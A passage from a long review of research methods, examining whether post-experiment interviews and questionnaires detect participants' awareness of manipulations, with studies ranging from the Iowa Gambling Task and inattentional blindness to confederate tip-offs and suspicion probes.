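A similar dispute arose decades later over a card game described in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), by Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues. Players drew 100 cards from four decks, trying to make as much play money as possible. Every card paid $100 in two of the decks and $50 in the other two, but some cards also carried a penalty. Players had to discover for themselves that, after penalties, the $100 decks lost an average of $25 per card while the $50 decks gained $25.

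The experimenters stopped the game after 20 cards and then after every ten. Each time, they used two open prompts, asking players to tell them everything they knew about what was happening and how they felt about the game. On average, players expressed a hunch about the decks at about card 50 and could explain it at about card 80. But they seemed to favour the good decks before they had a hunch, and their skin conductance, a measure of slight sweating, rose more before they chose from a bad deck than from a good one. Bechara's group concluded that emotional signals from the body, which they called *somatic markers*, could guide choices before conscious knowledge did.

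Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, pointed out that the early preference for the good decks wasn't statistically significant and thought the questions were too broad. An open question may not prompt players to recall everything they know, players may keep quiet about ideas they still consider tentative, and some people talk more than others.

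They gave the original questions to 20 students and a structured questionnaire to another 20, at the same points in the game. The questionnaire asked players to:

- rate each deck and explain the rating
- estimate the average net result of each deck
- estimate its usual win, the number of losses in ten cards and the average loss
- name the one deck they would choose if they had to stay with it for the rest of the game.

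The third item lets the researchers calculate what a player should expect from a deck, even if the player has never worked it out:

expected result = win − (losses in ten cards / 10) × average loss.

For example, a player might report that a deck pays $100 a card and takes away $1,250 about once in ten cards. On those figures, the deck loses an average of $25 per card (100 − 0.1 × 1,250 = −25). This player knows enough to avoid the deck, but might only say "not sure yet" when asked what is going on in the game.

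From card 20 onwards, most players who got the questionnaire showed knowledge of the best decks on every measure. Their answers showed it more reliably than their choices did, perhaps because some players were still trying out the other decks. Nearly everyone who chose well could give figures that favoured that choice. One exception was a player who seemed to be choosing at random. Another gave figures that favoured the wrong decks, but her written explanations contained enough to justify her choices.

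The questionnaire only partly explains these early dates, because Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good deck. They counted a deck as good if it had paid well for that player so far. The $100 decks look best early on because the big penalties come later, so a player who favoured a $100 deck at card 20 could count as knowing the best strategy. When Maia and McClelland (2005) went back to the original definition, on every measure at least 80% of players knew by card 50 that the $50 decks were good.

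That isn't much earlier than the hunches Bechara's group reported. The bigger change is in how early players could give reasons. By card 50, most could give figures that favoured the good decks, whereas players in the original experiment needed about 80 cards to explain their preference. Raters using a strict criterion judged that 60% of the 20 students who got only the open questions never explained both good decks.

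In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues accepted that the result undermined simply asking people what they know, but not that it undermined their theory. They said the theory was about whether emotional signals assist decisions, not about whether people lack conscious knowledge. Their main evidence came from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. Some of these patients could say which decks were bad but kept choosing them, and their skin conductance didn't rise before those choices.

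Maia and McClelland answered that the patients might have trouble abandoning a choice that had paid off at first. When another laboratory reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, similar patients played about as well as other people. Maia and McClelland argued that the evidence could be explained without somatic markers, but did not claim to have disproved them. The two sides nearly agreed that the open questions had missed a lot of what healthy players knew.

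### Recognising what nobody mentioned

Bargh, Chen and Burrows reported that words about old age made students walk more slowly. In their funnel interview, only one of 19 students showed awareness. When Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 students in 2012, they asked several kinds of question, and the answers depended heavily on the kind.

None of the students reported noticing anything unusual about the sentences. Among those who had seen the old-age words, 4 people (about 7%) said that the sentences had to do with old people. But in a forced choice among four pictures, the students who had seen those words picked the elderly person more often than chance. Of all the students, 96% said they saw no link between the sentences and how they had walked.

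Doyen and colleagues concluded that most of the students who saw the old-age words had been aware of the theme, but the forced-choice result doesn't establish that. A group can beat chance if a minority recognises the theme and everyone else guesses, or if the pictures help some people connect the words for the first time.

The old-age words also did not measurably slow the students, so there was no slowing for them to notice. Hidden sensors timed the two groups at 6.27 and 6.39 seconds, which was not a significant difference. In a second experiment, the researchers led some experimenters to expect slow walking and others to expect fast walking. The old-age words slowed students only when the experimenter expected slow walking, from 6.52 to 6.95 seconds. Those students also rated their own walking as slower than usual, so they were somewhat aware of their behaviour, but 95% of the students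 who had seen the old-age words still denied any link with the sentences.

The effect has not held up well. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming*, a critical blog post that pools 15 tests from studies up to 2012, estimates an average effect of 0.42 standard deviations after correcting for publication bias, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.71. The two original experiments, with 30 students each, found effects of 1.04 and 0.79. The post also cites a 2023 meta-analysis of behaviour priming in general, in which the average effect in preregistered studies was 0.02, close to zero. If the words didn't change how fast people walked, the students who denied a link were correct, and we can't learn from their answers whether people notice such influences when they do occur.

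### People who said "no"

In *inattentional blindness*, people who are concentrating on one thing fail to report something else in plain view. In the famous example, a person in a gorilla suit walks through a basketball game while viewers count passes. Researchers usually measure the effect by asking whether people noticed anything unusual. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) ran five experiments with over 25,000 participants to test what people who answer "no" still know about what they failed to report.

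In the first experiment, participants judged which arm of a briefly displayed cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared near the edge of the display for a fifth of a second. The researchers asked whether people had noticed anything unusual on that trial that had not been there before. Of 374 people, 107 said no. The researchers then told everyone there had been a red line and asked whether it was on the left or the right. Of those who had said no, 68 chose the correct side (64%), where guessing would give 50%.

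At least two explanations fit the 64%. About 27% of these people may have known the side while the rest guessed at random, which would give 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.5, or about 64%. Or all of them may have had a faint impression that was right slightly more often than wrong. The group result shows that some information survived, but not which of the 107 people had it. Nartker and colleagues prefer the second explanation, in which awareness comes in degrees.

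In a larger version of the experiment, even the 204 people who said no with high confidence did better than chance on the line's position. This suggests that the result doesn't come only from people who were unsure and said no to play it safe.

To measure how cautious people were, the researchers also needed some who had nothing to notice. In three of the experiments, some participants saw no extra object but got the same questions. In one of these experiments, 71% of the people who saw an extra shape said they had noticed something, and so did 7% of those who saw no extra shape. These are the hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F* of the question. *Signal detection theory* combines them into two separate quantities:

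d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. The quantity d′ measures how well people can tell whether the object is present, and c measures how much evidence they want before they say yes. The value of c is zero for someone with no preference for either answer and positive for someone who leans towards "no".

With *H* at .71 and *F* at .073, d′ is 2.01 and c is 0.45, so people leaned towards "no". Without that leaning, the same information would have led 84% of those who saw the shape to say yes, along with 16% of those who saw nothing extra. The question would have detected more real awareness but also produced more false reports. So when more people say yes after a change of wording, they may have better access to what they know, be more willing to say yes, or both. A researcher can't separate these explanations without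 a group that had nothing to notice.

Such a group also shows whether people favor one answer when they guess. In the second experiment the line was either red or blue, and 78% of the people who saw no line guessed blue. If every line had been blue, most people who had seen nothing would have guessed the color correctly and appeared to have noticed the line.

The amount of hidden knowledge also varied a great deal. In one task, an orange or green shape crossed the display for five seconds while people counted bouncing squares. Those who said they hadn't noticed it could still report its colour and shape slightly better than chance, with scores equivalent to about 52% correct for colour and 55% for shape. They could not tell which side it had been on. Their answers show that they perceived something, but for most practical purposes they had missed the shape.

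Some researchers follow the first question with several more yes-or-no questions, each a little more specific. Nartker and colleagues point out that people who have already said no may keep saying no to avoid contradicting themselves. A choice such as "left or right?" doesn't have this problem, because people can answer it without taking back their earlier no.

### Four requirements

Shanks and St. John (1994) and Newell and Shanks (2014) turned problems like these into criteria for a measure of awareness. In *On the other side of the mirror*, Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2014) explain four of these criteria and argue that a study must meet all four to establish that something happened without awareness.

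To be sensitive enough, a question must detect the relevant knowledge at least as well as the behaviour does. Levin's first four questions failed this test because the participants' sentences reflected knowledge that their answers didn't. The open questions in the card game also failed, since players can act on a tentative idea long before they consider it worth reporting.

A question is relevant only if it covers the knowledge that could have produced the behaviour. Greenspoon asked about his own rule, while some of Dulany's students were following a different rule that gave the same results. A question can also be sensitive but irrelevant. The four pictures detected students' recognition of the old-age theme better than an open question did, but the original claim was that students didn't know the words affected their walking. They had to read the words to unscramble the sentences, so their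 awareness of the theme is weak evidence against that claim.

**Immediacy** requires the researcher to ask at the time of the behaviour, because people may later forget what they knew. The card players answered questions every ten cards, whereas Greenspoon's students answered only at the end. But questions during the task can draw attention to the things they mention. In the card game this effect was small. Players who got the detailed questionnaire tended to choose the best decks more often on the next card, but the two groups' overall performance did not differ significantly.

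**Reliability** here requires that answers not depend on what participants think the researcher wants or on how they want to appear. This is narrower than the usual meaning, which is that repeated measurements agree. Participants in an inattentional blindness experiment may deny noticing the extra object because noticing it would suggest that they weren't concentrating on their task. Orne's pact of ignorance makes answers unreliable in the same way.

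According to Doyen and colleagues, the usual funnel interview meets none of the four criteria. Any interview held after the task does fail the immediacy criterion, but the claim is too sweeping for the other three, which depend largely on the questions asked. An interviewer can ask what participants were trying to do, as Dulany did, and can finish with a forced choice. The criticism fits best where researchers ask a few general questions and treat silence as proof that people were unaware.

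It is also hard to meet all four criteria at once. Asking during the task is more immediate but may make participants aware of the influence, and a very specific question is more sensitive but tells them what the researcher is looking for. Cognitive psychologists still argue over whether anyone has fully met the criteria, even in experiments that flash words for a few hundredths of a second and test on many trials whether people can detect them.

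### Knowledge that played no part

A detailed question can show that participants knew something without showing that they used that knowledge. Maia and McClelland make this point about their own experiment. Players may have worked out their estimates only when they reached the question, by thinking back over the cards they had seen. The same memories could have guided their choices directly, without any conscious reasoning. Or a separate emotional process could have guided the choices while conscious knowledge built up alongside it. The experiment does show that the choices can be explained without an unconscious process.

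When someone who "saw nothing" correctly guesses in a forced choice that the line was on the left, the guess may come from a faint conscious impression or from information that never became conscious. Nartker and colleagues think a deliberate, correct judgement about an object should count as evidence of conscious perception unless there is a good reason to think otherwise, but they accept that their data don't rule out guesses based on unconscious information. If such guesses occur, a researcher who requires chance-level guessing before calling anything unconscious will reject real cases of unconscious perception. Some psychologists whose work Doyen and colleagues review therefore think it may be impossible to find a measure that detects all conscious knowledge and nothing else.

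If people show no knowledge even when asked a very sensitive question, that is good evidence that they had none to use. But if they do show some, the researcher has to find out by other means whether it made a difference.

One way to test whether knowledge produces the effect is to change what people know and see whether their behaviour changes. In an experiment that Maxwell describes, Weinstein and Lawson rewarded plural nouns but told participants different amounts about the procedure. Those who learned the rule halfway through did far better than everyone else. Those who knew only that one type of response was correct also improved, and those who received no information did no better than people who got no reward. So knowledge can produce the effect, but this doesn't prove that it did so in experiments where nobody explained the rule.

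Another way is to keep people too busy to form hypotheses. Maia and McClelland suggested giving card players a second task. Dixon and Oakes had already tried something similar with verbal conditioning in 1965, when they had some students name colours in the pauses between sentences. According to Dixon, these students learned as much as those whose pauses were free. Among students with free pauses, those who knew what earned approval learned more, but in the colour-naming group no measure of awareness was significantly related to learning.

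This is the best evidence in the dispute that detailed questions can pick up knowledge that the learning doesn't depend on. If hypotheses had driven the learning, colour naming should have reduced it. But the students may have formed quick, partial hypotheses during the sentences, acted on them, and lost track of them while naming colours. In that case the interview missed knowledge that did affect the learning, because the questions came only at the end.

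## Do participants who know about the manipulation admit it?

To find out how much awareness an inquiry misses, some psychologists have had a *confederate*, an assistant who poses as another student, tell some participants about the manipulation before the session. Ideally, these participants are chosen at random, and the experimenter doesn't know who they are. After the task, the experimenter asks the usual questions. The share of informed participants who admit what they knew is a direct estimate of the inquiry's hit rate.

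The estimate assumes that participants know what they have been told. Participants who weren't listening, or who didn't believe the stranger in the corridor, can honestly deny knowing anything, which makes the question seem worse at detecting knowledge than it is. It therefore helps if the experiment also shows that the tip changed what participants did.

### Telling the secret but not the source

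In 1967, Levy used the sentence task in which the experimenter says "good" after "I" or "we". A confederate told 16 students how it worked, and another 16 got no information. In the interview, the informed students were significantly more likely to say what had prompted the "good", according to *The relationship between awareness and verbal conditioning* (Richman, Riddle and colleagues, 1970). But only one of those 16 admitted having been given information beforehand, according to *Assessing the Adequacy of Postexperimental Inquiries in Deception Research* (Blackhart, Brown and colleagues, 2012).

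Most of Levy's informed students therefore hid that they had been tipped off, even though as a group they were more willing to reveal what they had learned from the tip. Blackhart's team distinguishes *awareness* from *admission*. Participants show awareness if they reveal any knowledge or suspicion of the manipulation, the deception or the true purpose. They make an admission if they say they had information about the study before it began. The hit rates for the two can differ greatly.

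Richman and colleagues repeated Levy's experiment with 80 students. A confederate spoke to half of them, claiming to have just finished the session. The confederate said the experimenter seemed to want "I" or "we", and added, "Better not say I told you about it." The informed students used those pronouns far more often than the uninformed ones in the first 20 trials, before the experimenter had said "good" to anyone, so as a group they had clearly understood the tip. In the interview, 29 of the 40 informed students (72.5%) and 26 of the 40 uninformed students (65%) stated the rule.

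The uninformed students then heard "good" after the right pronouns for 50 trials and could work out the rule for themselves, so the 65% is not a false-alarm rate. It is more puzzling that 11 informed students didn't state a rule they had heard from the confederate and had the chance to observe. The experimenter had stopped saying "good" for the last 30 trials, and Richman's team thought this might have affected the students' memory of the rule or their motivation to report it. The students may also have been doing what the confederate asked.

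Far fewer participants answered honestly when researchers asked about the tip itself. Sagarin, Rhoads and Cialdini (1998) had a confederate give participants the answer to a task, and 1 of 81 admitted receiving it. In *The good-subject effect* (2008), Nichols and Maner had a confederate tell 100 participants the supposed hypothesis, and according to Blackhart's team, none admitted being told. If more than about 3% of people would admit it, a sample of 100 would probably have included at least one who did.

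An often-cited 1971 result is weaker evidence about interviews than it seems. In *Effect of positive feedback on compliance following transgression*, McMillen and Austin tested 80 male students, who arrived in pairs. In the waiting room, a confederate told half of them that he had taken a multiple-choice test and that most of the correct answers were "B". The experimenter then asked each pair whether they had been in the experiment before or heard anything about it. Nobody said yes. Blackhart's team counts this as a failure of the post-experimental inquiry, but the experimenter asked the question before the test, and each student had to answer in front of the other.

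The informed students went on to mark "B" 15.0 times on average, compared with 11.0 for the others, so some of them used the tip they had just denied having. All 40 may not have believed it, since anyone who fully trusted the confederate would have marked "B" more than 25 times out of 50. They denied having the tip before they heard that a high score would count towards their course grade, so the grade wasn't their reason for denying it.

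Participants in other experiments were more honest. *The Costs of Deception* (Ortmann and Hertwig, 2002) reports that in two experiments by Newberry (1973), the share of participants who lied about the tip ranged from about 30% to about 80%, depending on the condition. More of them told the truth on a questionnaire than to an experimenter. Golding and Lichtenstein (1970) scored admission from 1 to 4, and their informed participants averaged 2.40, close to the middle of the scale. Participants admitted more if the experimenters had told them that honest answers mattered for the scientific integrity of the study.

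The share of informed participants who admitted knowing about the manipulation ranged from zero to about 70%. The experiments differ in what the confederate revealed, who asked the participants about it, and how they phrased the question, so averaging the results would make little sense.

### Does the hidden knowledge change the results?

Participants' silence about a tip-off matters because knowing the hypothesis can change how they respond. In the Nichols and Maner experiment, participants who had heard the hypothesis tended to respond in ways that confirmed it, though this depended partly on their attitude to the experiment and the experimenter. If a wish to help also makes them hide what they knew, as in Orne's pact of ignorance, the inquiry is most likely to miss the people whose data are most distorted.

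In *Deception in Experiments*, Hertwig and Ortmann reviewed eight studies in which researchers gave participants some foreknowledge. The results were mixed, but specific information tended to change behaviour. Participants acted differently on at least some measures when a confederate had told them the real purpose, or when the experimenter had said that deception would occur. A general warning that some experiments involve deception mostly made no difference. One of the researchers, Finney, suggested that such a warning only confirms what participants already assume.

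### 624 students and a fake test score

The largest of these experiments is Study 2 in the paper by Blackhart and colleagues. A confederate met each of 624 psychology students in the corridor. The confederate told 313 of them that the researchers would set a social perception task and then falsely claim they had done really well or really badly, to manipulate their mood. The other 311 students, the naive group, talked with a confederate but weren't told this.

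The students read descriptions of two people and answered questions about their personalities. The experimenter, who didn't know which students had heard the secret, pretended to score the answers. Half the students heard that they had got 54 out of 60 right, and the others that they had got 18, against a supposed average of 36. The students then filled out a mood questionnaire before the inquiry, in which half answered an experimenter's questions and half typed their answers alone at a computer. The researchers also offered half the students a $5 gift certificate for correctly stating the purpose of the study. Two raters who didn't know which group each student was in scored awareness and admission from 1 (none) to 5 (complete).

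Before debriefing, awareness averaged 1.78 across all the students. The informed group scored only 0.24 standard deviations higher than the naive group. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen informed student would outscore a randomly chosen naive student about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

The students answered more questions after the experimenter explained the deception. The figures marked "about" in this table are calculated from the overall averages and the sizes of the group differences.

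| Average score (1 to 5) | Before debriefing | After debriefing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Awareness, informed students | about 1.9 | 2.50 |
| Awareness, naive students | about 1.7 | 2.14 |
| Admission, informed students | about 1.3 | 1.62 |
| Admission, naive students | 1.10 | 1.07 |

The paper reports an average admission score of 1.21 for the informed students before debriefing. That can't be right if the naive students averaged 1.10 and everyone together averaged 1.22. The 1.21 is probably the overall average printed in the wrong place. Either way, almost nobody admitted getting the tip. Even after debriefing, the informed students averaged 1.62, so fewer than one in six of them can have received the top score.

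Awareness scores rose after debriefing in both groups, and the gap between the groups, measured in standard deviations, hardly changed. Some naive students may have had real suspicions that they now felt free to mention. Others may have claimed to have known all along to avoid looking gullible, a possibility Blackhart and colleagues also consider. The researcher can't tell these students apart, so asking about suspicion after the debriefing produces more reports but doesn't make the informed students easier to identify.

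Admission followed a different pattern. The naive students stayed at the bottom of the scale, while the informed students admitted somewhat more, so the difference between the groups grew to 0.60 standard deviations. Few people invent a conversation, so a "yes" to "Did anyone tell you about this study?" is good evidence at either point, although a "no" is nearly worthless. The debriefing may not account for all of the improvement, because all the students answered the later questions on a computer, and many were being asked for a second time.

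### Stronger appeals and more questions

In Study 3, the researchers tried to fix what they thought had gone wrong. The confederate talked to participants inside the laboratory, where there were fewer distractions. All 139 students answered on a computer with the experimenter out of the room and had to spend at least five minutes on the questions. The researchers also added questions, appealed more strongly to scientific integrity, and improved the wording of the question about prior information. Instead of a gift certificate, half the students could earn an extra research credit, which they needed for their course, by correctly stating the study's purpose.

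The deception was also harsher. The students filled in a personality questionnaire and received their true score for extraversion. The experimenter then told them that people of their type have bad relationships and that they would end up alone later in life. The confederate had warned 69 of the students to expect a fake personality profile that was "just a trick used to manipulate your feelings".

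Of these 69 students, 36 (52%) scored 4 or 5 for awareness. The other 33 had heard that the profile would be fake but didn't clearly say so. The 52% is the paper's clearest estimate of the share of informed people who can be identified by asking, and the researchers had included nearly everything they could think of in the procedure.

Average awareness across both groups was 2.99, far above the 1.78 in Study 2. Blackhart and colleagues suggest that the improvements made students more forthcoming, but this can't be the whole explanation if it means that more of the informed students admitted what they knew. Even if all 36 high scorers had received a 5 and the other 33 informed students a 3, the naive students would need to have averaged about 1.95 to bring the overall average to 2.99, and that is still higher than the overall average in Study 2. So the naive students also reported more suspicion,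 perhaps because the questionnaire was longer, or because a prediction of lifelong loneliness is harder to believe than a bad test score.

Admission averaged 1.44, only slightly higher than the 1.22 in Study 2. Across all the students in Study 3, awareness and admission were almost unrelated (r = .08), so students who openly said that the feedback was fake were scarcely more likely than others to mention having heard about it in advance.

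### Why people keep quiet

In Study 4, the researchers asked 456 students directly how likely they would be to tell the experimenter what they knew or suspected in seven imaginary situations that might come up in an experiment. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very), the average was 2.62 if nobody asked them and 3.49 if a computer questionnaire did. Asking in person or on paper gave similar results to the computer. The students thought the average participant would be less forthcoming than they were, at 2.24 if nobody asked and 3.11 if the computer did. People tend to describe themselves flatteringly, so the figures for other people may be more accurate.

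The students then ticked the worries that would influence the decision.

| Worry | For themselves | For the average participant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruining the study | 44% | 35% |
| Losing credit or payment | 39% | 59% |
| Getting someone else into trouble | 35% | 38% |
| Getting into trouble | 31% | 42% |
| Looking like a fool | 26% | 33% |

Some students added their own reasons, saying they wouldn't want to be a snitch, wouldn't care enough to say anything, or would assume that whatever had happened was part of the experiment.

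These figures indicate what participants worry about, but not how often each worry keeps someone silent. The items read "if I did/did not tell", so a student who ticked "ruining the study" might have worried that speaking up would ruin it or that keeping quiet would, and the second worry is a reason to be honest. The situations were also imaginary, and many people who expect to speak up probably wouldn't. The averages for being asked directly are all above the middle of the scale, which doesn't fit well with how the students in Study 2 behaved.

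An appeal to scientific integrity might help with participants who worry about ruining the study, because they learn that a polite lie puts it at greater risk than an awkward answer. It doesn't address the wish to protect another student. For that, the social psychologist Elliot Aronson and his colleagues recommended telling participants that information sometimes gets passed on by mistake, and that the experimenter doesn't care who passed it on. The wording in Study 3 followed this advice, but the admission rate stayed low.

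### What helped, and by how much

Questioning participants by computer instead of by interviewer raised awareness scores in Study 2 by 0.28 standard deviations but made no significant difference to admission. Newberry had found that a questionnaire increased admission, and Blackhart and colleagues think his wording may explain the difference. Some of his participants read that others had been paid to tell people about the study, which makes admitting knowledge of it sound harmless.

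Offering participants a $5 gift certificate for naming the study's purpose raised awareness scores by 0.27 standard deviations. In Study 3, students who could earn an extra credit for naming it averaged 3.30 for awareness, compared with about 2.7 for the rest.

In Study 2, the computer and the reward seem to have raised scores by similar amounts whether or not a student had received the tip, since the analysis found no significant interactions for awareness. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a change in how readily people say yes than an improvement in how well the question separates those who know from those who don't. The naive students had a real deception to suspect, so some of their extra reports may have been accurate. But a prize for the right answer also encourages people to work out the study's purpose when they are asked.

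The reward had a clearer drawback in Study 3, where students who could earn it were less likely to admit to prior information. The informed students without a reward admitted the most. Blackhart and colleagues speculate that the others feared losing the credit if they revealed that they had been told the answer. This is plausible, since students may have thought the reward was for working out the purpose themselves and that using a tip was cheating. In Study 2, the reward's effect on admission depended on the fake score. Students who thought they had failed admitted slightly more when they could earn the certificate, and students who thought they had succeeded admitted slightly less. This effect was tiny, and the researchers had no explanation for it.

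An appeal to scientific integrity made participants in Golding and Lichtenstein's experiment more likely to admit that they knew about the manipulation. Study 3 can't show how much the stronger appeal added, because every participant received it and the researchers changed many other things at the same time.

The mood manipulation made no clear difference to either measure in Study 2. Researchers can make some easy improvements, but none solves the problem. For example, asking the questions on a computer removes the person whom the participant might disappoint. Offering a reward is riskier, and researchers who mainly want to know whether participants have been talking to each other should probably not do it.

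The Association for Psychological Science article *Does Psychology Need More Effective Suspicion Probes?* quotes the psychologist David Chester as saying that all social psychologists who use these probes are "using completely unvalidated measures". The experiments with informed participants are the closest thing to a validation test, and they give very little support to the assumption that participants who deny knowing about the manipulation are telling the truth.

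### Someone who works it out alone

The awareness figures, 52% in Study 3 and 72.5% in the sentence task, are the better comparison for someone who spots a persuader's hidden aim mid-conversation without help. The 1 in 81 figure doesn't apply to her because it is the rate at which people admitted to being tipped off, and nobody tipped her off. She also has no informant to protect and has broken no rule, so two of the five worries in Study 4 largely disappear.

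Those figures come from people with something to hide. If an informed student says "I think the feedback was fake," the experimenter may ask why, and an honest answer would reveal the confederate's role. Someone who noticed a persuader steering the conversation can describe what the persuader did without exposing anyone else, which suggests that probes should detect a higher proportion of these participants.

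On the other hand, people who work out the manipulation alone might admit it less often than people told by a confederate. The confederate explained it plainly, whereas a person who works it out alone may have only a vague impression that the conversation kept returning to one subject. She may not think this is worth mentioning, or may not be sure enough to accuse anyone. She still cares about being paid and worries about spoiling the study. She may also be embarrassed, particularly if she saw what the persuader was doing and changed her mind anyway. If she saw it and resisted, she may be proud of that and eager to report it. A survey could then identify most of the people who noticed and resisted but miss many who noticed and gave in, which would make it seem that the persuader failed whenever people saw through the attempt.

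In a 1996 experiment by Taylor and Shepperd, participants discovered the deception themselves. The experimenter gave them false feedback, told them not to communicate, and left the room on a pretext. They talked anyway, compared their feedback, and realised that it was false. None of them revealed this in the interview afterwards. No confederate had tipped them off, so protecting an informant can't be the only reason participants stay silent. But these participants could hardly have explained how they knew without admitting that they had ignored the instruction and exposing the others.

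The estimate of how many participants noticed depends on which hit rate is used. Suppose that 10% of the people in a persuasion study report noticing the persuader's aim, and that all of these reports are correct. A hit rate of 72.5% would mean that about 14% noticed, and a hit rate of 52% would mean that about 19% did. Neither rate was measured on people who had worked out a secret on their own and had nothing to hide.

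## Do the questions create the suspicion they record?

An interview can also produce the opposite error, recording awareness in someone who noticed nothing until the experimenter asked. Staats (1969), in *Experimental demand characteristics and the classical conditioning of attitudes*, raised this objection to Page's 17 questions in the same issue of the journal. Zanna, Kiesler and Pilkonis (1970), in *Positive and Negative Attitudinal Affect Established by Classical Conditioning*, quote his main point, that questionnaires may "produce varying levels of 'awareness' as well as measure it".

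Critics of the long interviews about verbal conditioning made a similar argument. In Page's experiment, a student who had come to like "yof" without knowing why could read question 8, work out from her own rating what the experimenter must have expected, and feel that she had known it all along. If most conditioned students did this, Page would have found a strong effect among the aware students and none among the others, even though the conditioning came before the awareness.

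Page's study had some protection against this because students took the surprise memory test before they saw the questionnaire. Success on the test correlated at .79 with the judges' verdicts on contingency awareness, and the highest correlation possible given the group sizes was .88. But the test covered only the pairing. No comparable evidence supports the students' reports that they knew what the experimenter expected, and Page's explanation depends most on those reports.

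The distribution of the scores is harder to reconcile with Staats's objection. Only two of the unaware students had the maximum conditioning score. For Staats to be right, a few written questions would have had to convince nearly every strongly conditioned student that they had known the expectation beforehand, which is unlikely.

Zanna and colleagues avoided the problem by asking very little. They told 50 women which word would signal that electric shocks were coming and which would signal that they were over. A second experimenter then had the women rate these words in a supposedly separate study. To check for suspicion, the first experimenter handed out an anonymous form that he said came from the psychology department and that he wasn't allowed to see. Each woman described the purpose of both studies in her own words and sealed the form in an envelope. All of them repeated the cover stories,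 and none connected the two studies in the conversation afterwards. Such a form is unlikely to plant a suspicion. But a woman who had briefly wondered whether the studies were connected had little reason to write it down, so the forms are weaker evidence than they seem that nobody was suspicious.

### How a question can produce a yes

The objection covers at least three processes, which should leave different traces in the answers.

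Participants may learn about the influence from the question itself. Anyone who reads "What syllable was always or usually paired with words of pleasant meaning?" now knows that there was such a syllable. If participants are learning this way, few will mention the pairing in response to the open questions, many will mention it once they reach the question that reveals it, and their details will match that question's wording. Many honest participants will also say that they only just thought of it, so asking when they noticed the pairing should identify them.

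Other participants know that they noticed nothing but say yes anyway, either because the experimenter seems to want it or because "no" would make them look gullible. They can easily say yes, but they will find it much harder to answer "What did you notice?", so their explanations are likely to be vague. They are also likely to say yes when asked about things that never happened. These false reports are probably most common when participants have just learned that the experimenter fooled them.

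A third kind of participant is sincere. She thinks nobody would ask whether she was suspicious unless there was something to be suspicious about. She remembers that the experimenter hesitated over the instructions, and she concludes that she found this odd at the time. Anonymity and appeals to honesty won't change her answer, because she believes it. She can also supply details, but they will depend on what she now thinks the deception was. Participants like her should report more suspicion if experimenters tell them that the study used deception, and their reported suspicions should start to resemble the deception if experimenters tell them what it was.

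### Admitting the deception first

The preprint *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion* tests these last predictions. It was motivated by several studies in which participants who said they were suspicious had behaved as if the deception had worked on them. These participants may have believed the cover story throughout the task and become suspicious only when they saw the probe.

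The researchers varied whether they admitted to using deception before they gave participants the suspicion probe. In Experiment 1, the admission did not increase the suspicion that participants reported. In Experiment 2, what participants suspected did not reflect what the researchers had admitted. The researchers conclude in their preprint that suspicion probes are unlikely to make participants overreport suspicion by tipping them off.

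The first result doesn't rule out that the probe itself creates suspicion, because participants answered a probe whether or not they had heard the admission. If the probe alone convinces people that there was a deception, the admission adds nothing new, and the two groups will look the same however much suspicion the probe creates. Experiment 2 partly addresses this problem. A general probe might suggest that something was false, but it can't reveal what, whereas the admission could. If people based their suspicions on what they had just learned, their answers should have shown it.

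The experiments also count against the idea that people say yes to avoid looking gullible, since someone who has just heard about a deception has a good reason to claim they saw through it. They are less relevant to Page's question 13, which states the whole manipulation, so a participant can agree without describing anything. As with any null result, the experiments may have missed a small effect.

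Awareness scores rose after debriefing among the 624 students given fake test results, which seems to contradict the preprint. But those students were answering for the second time, and no comparison group answered twice without a debriefing in between. The preprint is better evidence on whether believing in a deception inflates reports of suspicion, because the researchers manipulated the admission itself. Still, a full debriefing might embarrass people more than a brief admission does, and lead some of them to claim they knew.

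### People with nothing to notice

A false report is easiest to identify when the participant had nothing to notice. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with an AI system that argued for a policy. One group first saw a card labelling the content as AI-generated, and a banner repeated this during the chat. Another group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions to change their opinion. The control group saw neither the label nor the instructions.

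At the end, participants said whether they remembered the label. In the group that had seen only the label, 483 of 494 people (97.8%) remembered it correctly. In the control group, which had seen no label, 150 of 509 people (29.5%) also said they remembered one.

The 97.8% is so far above the control group's 29.5% that most of those people must really have seen the label. If only 35% had said yes, nearly all their reports could have been false, and nobody would have known without the control group.

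The control group probably found a label easy to imagine, since 98% of them said they had talked with an AI chatbot when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked. Some may have filled in the label from what they already knew, and others may just have been inclined to say yes. People made far fewer mistakes about the more unusual disclosure. Only 1.4% of those who had seen the plain label falsely remembered a statement of the chatbot's intent. The comparison isn't quite fair, because these participants could check their memory of a real card, whereas the control group had seen no card. Still, the false-alarm rate can differ greatly between two questions in the same survey.

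The Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive* describes a 2019 study by Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch in which more than 600 people played economic games and answered questions about suspicion. Some participants expressed suspicion even though the researchers deceived nobody. Participants from pools that allow deception were no more likely to express suspicion spontaneously than those from pools that ban it. However, people from psychology pools expressed more suspicion than people from economics pools, apparently in their answers to the direct questions.

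One explanation is that psychology students know about deception in experiments and read more into a question about it. They may also have had more real doubts that they hadn't thought worth volunteering. Having been deceived before doesn't seem to be the reason, because participants who remembered earlier deceptions were no more suspicious than the rest.

These participants were wrong to suspect a deception, but they may have reported their suspicion accurately. A player can sincerely wonder during a game whether her partner is real, even if the partner *is* real. The label question doesn't have this ambiguity, since nobody can correctly remember seeing a label that wasn't there. A group with nothing to notice therefore gives a clean false-alarm rate for noticing a particular thing, but for suspicion the rate mixes false reports with real but unfounded doubts.

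### Telling people that something was missing

If people are reluctant to accuse an experimenter of lying, the experimenter can raise the possibility of deception first. Mills (1976) developed the procedure in *A Procedure for Explaining Experiments Involving Deception* mainly for the participants' sake, because a debriefing can do harm unless the experimenter conducts it with great care. Psychologists also use the procedure to check for suspicion.

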